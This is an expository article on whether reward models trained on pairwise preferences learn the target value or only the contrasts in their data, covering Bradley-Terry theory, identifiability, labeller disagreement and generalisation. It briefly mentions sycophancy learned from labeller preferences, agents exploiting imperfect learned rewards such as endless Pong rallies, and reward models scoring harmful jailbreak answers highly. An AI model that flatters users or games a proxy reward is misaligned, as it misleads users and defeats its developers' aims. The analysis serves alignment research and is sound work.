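# Do reward models trained on pairwise comparisons represent the target value or only the contrasts in their data?

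## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what is in dispute

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjusts a language model towards behaviour people prefer. Nobody can write a formula for clarity or kindness, so people judge examples instead. The reward model learns from their judgements and then scores far more responses than people could read.

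The judgements usually come from comparisons in which a labeller, who may be a contractor, a user or another AI system, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The chosen and rejected responses form a preference pair, which includes no grade for either response and no reason for the choice. Yet the trained reward model scores responses one at a time, including responses unlike any that labellers compared. It is an open question whether those scores reflect how good a response is in general or only the features that happened to separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

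### Why labellers compare and do not grade

Someone who could not write a good answer about tax law can often pick the better of two, and Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why preference data works so well. It is a reason to collect judgements rather than written answers. Labellers may also grade the same answer differently, one giving it 4 out of 5 and another 3, which is a reason to ask them for comparisons instead of grades. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

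In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of how far several rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. But the comparisons produced a ranking in arbitrary units, with no common scale across categories of painting, so the researchers had to set one using the ratings on which the experts agreed.

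How much comparing helps depends on what is being judged. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges' assessments of candidate responses correlated at 0.71 when the judges compared candidates directly and at 0.36 when they scored each one separately. For quality, however, their separate scores already correlated at 0.59 or higher.

Some prompts lower the ratings of every response, for instance because the question is unpleasant or hard. Subtracting one response's rating from another's removes the effect of the prompt that both ratings share. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that this subtraction removes a source of error that remains when training on single ratings. They also proved that, for linear models, neither method is always better, because using differences can make the estimates noisier when prompts distort the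 ratings only slightly.

### From language model to scorer

Building a reward model begins with a base model, a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. For any prompt and response, the base model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden representation, and an output layer normally turns that list into probabilities for the next word. Developers discard the output layer and attach a reward head in its place. The head is a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden representation by a weight and adds up the results:

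$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the hidden representation, $w$ the weights of the head and $b$ a constant. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, $h$ comes from the last token of the response, when the network has processed the whole text. Training usually adjusts both the head and the network beneath it, so $w$ and $h$ both change.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. They took a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already tuned on human-written demonstrations, removed its final layer, and trained it on comparisons covering about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gave six pairwise comparisons, and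 a ranking of nine gave 36.

To learn from pairs, the network needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength and treats observed choices as noisy signs of those strengths. For two responses to one prompt,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

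Suppose the network scores one response 2 and the other 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73. With scores of 102 and 101 the probability is still about 0.73, because every term is multiplied by $e^{100}$, which cancels. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win and the ratings have no fixed zero.

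The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeller's actual choice. Writing $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one,

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and about 1.31 if the labeller chose the other. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, usually in a single pass through the pairs. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't determine their absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues had to set that level by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero before they used the reward model.

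After training, the reward model scores new responses without reference to the labelled pairs. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers also train the language model further on the highest-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores as reward to train the language model (now called the policy) to write responses that score higher. As the policy changes, its text differs more and more from the text labellers compared. Labellers never checked the reward model's extrapolation to such text. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model's extrapolation beyond the labelled data as "learned rather than observed".

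### Three answers

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example pair of responses to a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters shorter wavelengths more. The rejected response mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A contrast is a feature, or a mix of features, in which the two responses of a pair differ. Here the chosen response has more explanatory content, more technical vocabulary, a more formal tone and a few more words, and the label is compatible with a preference for any of these. The target value is the quality the labellers were asked to judge, as a function over all possible responses, including those in no dataset.

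One answer is that the reward model learns the target value. A single pair is ambiguous, but a large and varied collection is much less so. Over thousands of prompts, features such as length and formality sometimes go with the better response and sometimes with the worse one, so a network that predicts the labels well across all of them has to compute something close to quality. Some results fit this view. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that Christiano and colleagues trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on ratings of how well captions fit images and another on comparisons alone. On new examples, the two networks' scores matched the order of the human ratings almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.812 and 0.804.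 But the robotics rewards were simple functions of positions, distances and speeds. The caption comparisons also ranged across different images, whereas a reward model for language is normally trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The opposing answer is that the reward model learns only the contrasts in its data. The loss depends on differences within pairs, so a feature that never differs within a pair has no direct effect on it. If a feature always differs in the same direction as quality, the model can fit the comparisons just as well with that feature as with quality. On this view, a score is reliable only for responses that differ in the ways the training pairs differed. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) argues that when the chosen response is the best of N samples, the value of the data depends both on how good that response is and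 on which comparisons the dataset makes available. The common assumption that a larger N gives better data because it gives a better chosen response is therefore incomplete. Zhilin Zhao similarly argues that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach format or coarse refusal but not subtle truthfulness.

Christiano and colleagues also report such a failure. When they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the network captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The success with 700 comparisons came from a set-up that kept adding new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, so the two results are consistent.

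A third position is that the reward model learns the contrasts in its data and generalises them using distinctions the base model already represents. Thirty thousand prompts are too few to teach an untrained network what an insult or a factual error is, but the base model's training data contained many examples of both. The pairs only need to determine which of its existing distinctions should raise the score. Suppose the pairs reward correct answers about chemistry. If the base model represents correctness in much the same way across subjects, the preference will carry over to history, even if the dataset has no history pairs. If a textbook tone fits the chemistry pairs best, the preference for that tone will carry over instead. A reward model can therefore generalise well beyond its data and still be wrong, and two reward models built from different base models but trained on identical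 pairs should disagree on cases the pairs don't cover. Christiano and colleagues' experiments don't test this position, since they used no pretrained language model.

Developers most often report a reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs from the same source as its training data, but this figure does little to separate these positions. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were used in training. So the models had learned something the labellers shared, not just individual quirks. But the kinds of response stayed much the same between training and testing, and we would expect the models to succeed under those conditions on all three positions.

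### What it would mean to represent the value

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "represent", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the score rises and falls with the value on new inputs (tracking). It can mean that how good a response is can be recovered from the model's hidden representation (readability), usually with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to those internal numbers. Or it can mean that the score changes because that information changes (dependence).

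A property can be readable from a reward model's hidden representation without the score depending on it. Suppose true responses lie further along a direction $u$ in that representation than false ones. Moving the representation one step along $u$ changes the score by $w \cdot u$, where $w$ is the reward head's weight vector. If that product is zero, a probe can detect truth with high accuracy even though movement along $u$ has no effect on the score. Zhilin Zhao draws the same distinction for neural networks generally and points to interventions as the way to test it, either deleting a feature to see whether the behaviour disappears or adding it to see whether the behaviour appears. A score can also track quality without depending on it, as when it depends only on length and the longer responses are the better ones.

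| | Tracking on new inputs | Readability | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target value | Holds even for responses unlike the training pairs | Yes | Yes; deleting the information damages the scores |
| Contrasts only | Holds only while the trained contrasts go with quality | Not needed; pretraining may have left traces | Only on the features that separated the pairs |
| Contrasts extended by the base model | Holds where the base model's groupings match quality; varies with the base model | Likely, often before any reward training | On whichever existing features the pairs tied to the score |

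A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the reward model represents the target value, because both rival answers allow for it. Testing whether the reward depends on what the probe detects distinguishes the answers better, as does testing the model on inputs where quality and the trained contrasts predict different rewards.

### What labellers prefer and what is good

Labels are an imperfect proxy for quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert attributes both wordiness and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth, partly to the labellers. If labellers do prefer long or flattering answers, a reward model that scores such answers highly has learned their preferences correctly but still fails to measure quality.

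A reward model might overrate long answers because labellers like length, or because they choose strictly by accuracy and the accurate responses happen to be longer, so the network learns length instead. If labellers like length, more pairs from the same people will only reinforce the error. If they choose by accuracy, adding pairs in which the short response is the accurate one would help to correct it. Telling the two faults apart requires checking what labellers choose when length and accuracy conflict, as well as how the network scores the responses.

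The comparisons also depend on the instructions labellers receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted. Lambert's *Lecture 8* says that a reward model's single score reflects honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the labeller's culture and the interface the labeller used. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats reward models as targets for optimisation rather than as accurate representations of human values. There is also not always a single preference to represent. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons,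 a reward model that matches one labeller's choice contradicts another's.

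## What the comparison loss can and cannot determine

Suppose a developer could collect unlimited comparisons and always find the scores that minimize the loss. Anything about the target value that remained undetermined would be a limit of comparison data itself, which neither more labels nor a larger network could remove. Some of these limits are harmless, but others affect which response gets the highest score.

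### No common zero across prompts

Take any reward model $r(x,y)$ and add an amount $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. The addition cancels out of the score gap, the only thing that enters the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\big(r(x,y^+) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^-) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The added amount could be 5 for a chemistry question and −40 for a request for a poem. So the loss does not determine a separate number for each prompt, rather than only the single overall level that Ouyang and colleagues set by hand. We can't tell from the comparisons whether an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Zhao accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

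A shift in reward that depends only on the prompt is harmless for many purposes. Best-of-N sampling ranks responses to a single prompt, so a shift they all share cannot change their order. The shift is also harmless in the usual form of reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores but penalises the policy for drifting from its starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, includes a proof that two reward functions differing only by a prompt-dependent amount have the same optimal policy under this objective.

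The lack of a shared zero point across prompts matters when a developer ranks scores from different prompts together or applies one threshold to them all, for instance to keep the top-scoring tenth of a large pool of prompts and responses as training data. *Poolwise* (2026) examines this kind of selection, and whether a reward model's accuracy within prompts predicts the quality of the data it selects across prompts.

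The arbitrary zero point also matters when developers combine several reward models. A cautious developer might take the lowest of five scores, so that one low score is enough to reject a response. But if one model's zero is ten points lower on some prompt, that model will almost always give the lowest score, whatever the response is like. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their average towards zero. The penalty gives all the models the same convention for zero, but it adds no information about prompts, because a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones both average about zero.

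Comparing responses to different prompts would give the rewards for those prompts a common zero. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on such cross-prompt pairs and found that they picked better responses in best-of-500 sampling than models trained on ordinary pairs. The gain was largest where the responses to each prompt were very similar. Much of the gain therefore probably came from more varied pairs rather than from a common zero. The labels came from an existing reward model. If that model was itself trained only on same-prompt pairs, human judgements never determined how it scored responses to one prompt relative to responses to another.

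### What a set of pairs encodes

Most theory on preference learning assumes that every response has a true score and asks how fast training finds it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead. Among the pairs for a prompt $x$, let $F_x(y,y')$ be the share in which $y$ is the chosen response and $y'$ the rejected one. The conditional preference distribution is the rate at which $y$ wins when the two meet:

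$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{F_x(y,y')}{F_x(y,y') + F_x(y',y)}$$

If $y$ won 30 of its 40 comparisons with $y'$, its win rate against $y'$ is 0.75. These win rates are all the preference information in the pairs.

A Bradley-Terry model has only one number per response, so it cannot reproduce every possible set of win rates. If three responses beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no three numbers will do it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce the win rates exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

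$$\frac{F_x(y,y')}{F_x(y',y)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair that occurs. In words, the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ must split into a strength belonging to $y$ and a strength belonging to $y'$. The score is then the logarithm of the strength.

One way of building a dataset always meets this condition. Draw the chosen response from a distribution $p_+(y \mid x)$ and, independently, the rejected response from another distribution $p_-(y \mid x)$. The share of each combination is then a product, $F_x(y,y') = p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)$. Putting this into the condition gives $h = p_+/p_-$, and so

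$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

A response scores well if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Its frequency among the chosen responses alone does not determine its score.

What a reward model learns depends heavily on the rejected answers. Suppose that every answer to a prompt is detailed, short or off-topic, and that the chosen answers come from a good writer. The rejected answers come either from a weak model, whose answers are often off-topic, or from a wordy model.

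| | Detailed | Short | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency among chosen answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Frequency among rejected answers, weak model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score with the weak model | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Frequency among rejected answers, wordy model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Score with the wordy model | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

The good writer's answers are the same in each dataset, and each set of scores fits its own data perfectly. Detailed answers score highest when the weak model supplies the rejected answers, but short answers score highest when the wordy model does. The wordy model writes detailed answers exactly as often as the good writer, so detail no longer distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones and adds nothing to the score. In this example, the reward model learns only the contrasts in its data, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

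### The case of one stable judge

The obvious objection is that nobody in this example judged the answers, because the labels recorded who wrote each one. A detailed answer beats a short one 75% of the time in the data built with the weak model and 25% of the time in the data built with the wordy model. No judge with settled preferences between the two types could produce both figures.

So let one judge label every pair, with the win rates that the scores 1.10, 0 and −1.61 imply: detailed beats short 75% of the time, short beats off-topic 83% of the time, and detailed beats off-topic 94% of the time. If the three pairings are equally common, the short answer is the chosen one in 36% of pairs and the rejected one in 31%. Now raise the share of detailed-against-short pairs to 80%. The short answer is chosen in 28% of pairs and rejected in 62%, which looks like a collapse. But the optimal scores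 have not moved at all. The detailed answer still beats the short one three times in four, and a gap of 1.10 still reproduces that. (Taking the logarithm of chosen over rejected frequencies would give the wrong scores here, because that formula needs independent draws, and a judge who picks between two answers makes the chosen one depend on the rejected one.)

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove the general version. They suppose that a judge carries an implicit preference distribution $p^*(y)$ over responses, and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p^*(y_1)/(p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2))$. Whatever the method of sampling pairs, as long as every possible pair has some chance of appearing, the loss is lowest when

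$$e^{r(y)} \propto p^*(y)$$

On this reading, training a reward model is density estimation (recovering a probability distribution from samples), and the reward is the logarithm of the judge's distribution plus a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons between random numbers, a small network closely recovered a judge's two-peaked distribution.

This is the strongest statistical argument that a reward model represents the target value, and it assumes that the judge is stable, that the model can fit the judge's choices, and that every pair has a chance of appearing. It also assumes the right link between what the judge values and how the judge chooses. Dumoulin and colleagues show how easy it is to get that link wrong with text. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences have tiny probabilities. They built a synthetic judge from a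 language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the rule above, this judge preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. Averaging over tokens reversed the preference.

Real datasets fit this case to varying degrees. The simulated labels of Sun and colleagues come close, since one fixed reward model labelled pairs written by one language model. Eisenstein and colleagues used a portion of the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. This portion also comes close, because a single language model wrote the responses, although the people who compared them differ among themselves. InstructGPT's comparisons are similar. HH-RLHF as a whole fits less well, because its labellers judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other.

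When a synthetic dataset takes its chosen responses from a "good" generator and its rejected ones from a "bad" generator, there is no judge, and the log-ratio applies directly. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can arrange this on purpose to guarantee that Bradley-Terry fits. That fit does not establish what the scores mean. They also warn that when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are strongly dependent, and a Bradley-Terry model may be the wrong form for the preferences.

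### When no set of scores fits

What happens to the optimum when one number per response can't reproduce the win rates? Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss splits into a part that training cannot change and a weighted sum of misfits:

$$L(r) = \text{const} + Z \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\}) \sim \tilde P}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

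Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability is from the true one and is zero only when they match. $\tilde P$ is the comparison distribution, which gives how often each pair appears regardless of which response wins, and $Z$ is a constant. If some set of scores matches every win rate, every divergence is zero and the weights don't matter, which is why the stable judge's scores did not change. If no set of scores does, training finds the scores with the smallest weighted divergence, a KL projection of the preferences onto the Bradley-Terry family, and these scores depend partly on the comparison distribution.

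Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of simulated preferences. A Bradley-Terry model could represent the first kind but not the second, and its best-fitting scores were the same for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the networks' scores came close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first kind and 6.6 for the second. More data brought the scores closer to the best fit but could not remove the error caused by preferences the model cannot represent.

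Disagreement among labellers is a common cause of such misfit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they had. They prove that if every pair of alternatives is equally likely to appear and the scores can take any values, Bradley-Terry training ranks the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that in their version ranks each alternative by its average probability of beating another.

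Averages of this kind depend on which other answers are included. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B to A. With only these two answers, A scores higher. Now add an answer C, so that the majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%. B now has the highest score, though no labeller has changed their mind about A and B. Because a majority prefers A to each of the other answers, A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such winners among the known faults that preference learning inherits from Borda count.

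Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant annoys 80% of users by one unit and benefits the other 20% by ten units, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant loses four comparisons in five. Ratings on a common scale could reveal the gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context such as a user's income is hidden, no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons, however many there are. They also show that the order does come out right if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and identically distributed across responses. A split between rich and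 poor users doesn't meet this condition, though ordinary carelessness might roughly meet it.

Dumoulin and colleagues give a case where the compromise pleases nobody. One simulated judge likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and a model trained on their pooled choices, without labels showing who made each one, learns to serve it lukewarm. Similarly, when they mixed the choices of a judge who liked short sentences with those of a judge who liked long ones, the tuned language model wrote many sentences of medium length.

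Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real labels from HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This shows that the combined model blended two criteria as if they were one, but it is weak evidence for Borda count in particular, because most ways of blending would give a figure in between. Their synthetic experiment is better evidence for Borda count, because the learned scores followed it closely and departed from the average benefit. They also trained models that return a range of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the share of jailbreaks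 where the harmful answer ranked higher to between 13% and 20%.

The theorem is highly idealised. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas language models can produce an enormous number of related responses and keep changing while the data are being collected.

Even a single labeller with consistent values can produce win rates that no set of scores fits, if some differences are easier to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a labeller whose log-odds of choosing the better response equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention given to that pair. A near-even split can then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. Xing's example has three responses whose true order is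 A, B, C. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to notice. The majority choice is correct for every pair. But if all pairs are equally common, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so Bradley-Terry training ranks B first. With the same win rates, it would rank A first if A-against-B pairs made up 60% of the data and the other two pairings 20% each.

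To see whether real votes behave like this, Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, a pattern that no single set of scores can represent. Sampling noise alone would have produced 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The excess was small, and the best single set of scores lost an estimated 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. The excess may not come from attention, because pooling different prompts and voters can also create cycles. Xing also scored whole models rather than individual responses, so the result is weak evidence of how badly a single score might fit the responses to one hard prompt.

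Even if labellers judge consistently and the reward model matches their choices exactly, its scores may not measure the quality the developer asked about. For example, if labellers give the same bonus to every response in a familiar format, the win rates still satisfy the Bradley-Terry condition perfectly, and the scores include the bonus. Xing proves that the choices alone are not enough to separate value, attention and built-in biases like this one.

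### How much of the reward a developer needs

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general test for when ambiguity in the reward matters. If several reward functions would have produced exactly the same data, no amount of that data can single out one of them, so the reward is only partially identifiable. The ambiguity is harmless if all of these functions lead to the same result in the intended use, and dangerous otherwise. Shifts that depend only on the prompt are therefore harmless for best-of-N sampling but dangerous for selection across prompts.

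Their analysis concerns agents that move through an environment step by step, and it shows that labellers who make mistakes can reveal more than labellers who don't. Choices made without error reveal only the order of the options. If labellers err more often when two options are close, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their choices also reveal how close the options are, because a win rate of 55% implies a smaller gap than one of 95%. Unlimited comparisons of this kind, between stretches of behaviour of every length, determine the reward of every step that can occur. But the result requires the exact win rate of each pair, which takes many labels per pair, and it requires mistakes to follow the assumed pattern.

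Sun and colleagues argue that developers rarely need that much. A system that picks the highest-scoring response will pick the same one under any scores that keep the true order, so the reward model need only be correct up to a monotonic transformation, which can change the scores but not their order. They call this order consistency. The argument is sound for best-of-N sampling, which only requires the correct order within each prompt.

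Ranking responses correctly guarantees less when training a policy, because a policy produces a spread of responses and training compares their average scores. Suppose three responses have true values 0, 1.2 and 2. Always giving the middle response is better than choosing between the other two with equal probability, which averages 1. If the reward model scores them 0, 1.2 and 10, the order is still correct, but the gamble now averages 5 and training favours it. Skalse and colleagues find that even error-free comparisons don't contain enough information to guarantee an optimal policy where outcomes involve chance. The size of the scores also determines how far reinforcement learning will move the policy from its starting point to gain reward.

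The reward recovered from a given set of labels also depends on what the developer assumes labellers are comparing. For clips of behaviour in an environment, the standard approach assumes that they compare the total reward in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of one car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit and another escaping the wall with a scrape. The total reward is higher for the car about to crash. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. They prove that preferences formed this way identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whereas preferences based on total reward can fail to do so even with infinite data. Their measure also predicted people's choices better than total reward did in a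 simple grid-world game.

### Margin and connectivity

Returning to Bradley-Terry training on text, how much does a dataset reveal about responses it does not contain? Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern this. The margin is the gap in true score between two responses. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the model still puts the two in the right order. Connectivity describes how well the training pairs constrain the scores that the developer will later need. For a family of possible scoring functions $\mathcal{H}$ and a distribution $Q$ of test responses, it is

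$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q[f-g]}$$

where $\Delta f$ is the gap that function $f$ gives to a training pair, and the variance is taken within each prompt. The fraction is small if two functions nearly agree about the training pairs and yet disagree about the test responses. Suppose that in every training pair the two responses are either both polite or both rude. Adding 100 points to all polite responses then changes no gap in the training data, and connectivity is zero if $\mathcal{H}$ allows that addition. The algebra is the same as for a prompt-only shift, but the consequence is worse, because a new prompt may well have one polite response and one rude one. Connectivity thus makes precise the claim that a score is reliable only for the kinds of difference found in the training pairs. Because it depends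 on $\mathcal{H}$, it also shows where the claim can fail: a family of functions that cannot raise politeness separately from other qualities leaves less open.

Pukdee and colleagues measured both quantities on real data. They trained linear reward heads on the fixed internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested every head on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following prompts, using labels from a strong existing reward model.

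| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety comparisons, so they cover few of the differences that matter in the test, and their large margins don't compensate. SHP has smaller margins but better coverage, and it does better than both. Margin and connectivity don't fully explain accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and is slightly more accurate. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test was drawn from its own source. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

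Sun and colleagues note that a preference dataset with $N$ responses typically has only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears once, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. (In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, each of 130 models had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.) No chain of comparisons connects one pair of responses to another, so scores from different pairs are related only because the same network computes them from its representations of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can then recover differences in the true reward, provided that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a known representation. This assumption substitutes for the missing comparisons. Where it fails, many scoring functions fit the pairs equally well, and which one the network learns depends on the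 details of finite training.

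## How one comparison changes the score of an unseen response

The effect of a single training step on a reward model's scores is easiest to follow when the hidden representations stay fixed and training adjusts only the reward head. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) derives the effect for this setting.

### One step of training

Take a pair whose chosen response has the representation $h^+$ and whose rejected response has $h^-$. The gap between their scores is $w \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$, since the constant $b$ cancels. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the head's weights $w$ gives $-g\,(h^+ - h^-)$, where $g = \sigma(r^- - r^+)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the choice the labeller did not make. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against this gradient. With a learning rate $\eta$, which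 sets the size of the steps, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, g\,(h^+ - h^-)$$

Now take any other response, to any prompt, with representation $\bar h$. Its score was $w \cdot \bar h + b$, so the step changes it by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\,\langle \bar h,\; h^+ - h^- \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the same multiplying and adding that the head performs. The unseen response's score rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected response's, falls if that inner product is smaller, and stays the same if the two are equal. The factor $g$ is near 0 when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly, 0.5 when it scores both responses equally, and near 1 when it confidently ranks the pair wrongly. The equation does not include the labeller's reason for the choice.

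Each training step adds a multiple of a difference vector $h^+ - h^-$ to the head's weights, so training changes the weights only along the difference vectors in the data. If no pair differs in some direction, the weight in that direction keeps its starting value. That direction has no effect on the score if the weight started at zero, but a random starting weight continues to raise or lower the scores of responses that vary in that direction.

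The usual training methods complicate this slightly. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight that the comparisons don't affect drifts towards zero. The optimiser Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so a step may no longer be a combination of the difference vectors. Adam still leaves a weight at its random starting value if the corresponding entry is zero in every difference vector.

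### An example with three features

Suppose the representation consists of three numbers, for correctness, length and fluency, with ordinary prose at zero fluency and gibberish well below it. The head's weights start at zero. The data contain one pair, in which the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is not. The chosen response is also two units longer, and the two are equally fluent, so the difference vector is $(1, 2, 0)$. On the first step $g$ is 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 produces the weights $(0.05, 0.1, 0)$. Length gets twice the weight of correctness because the responses differ twice as much in length as in correctness.

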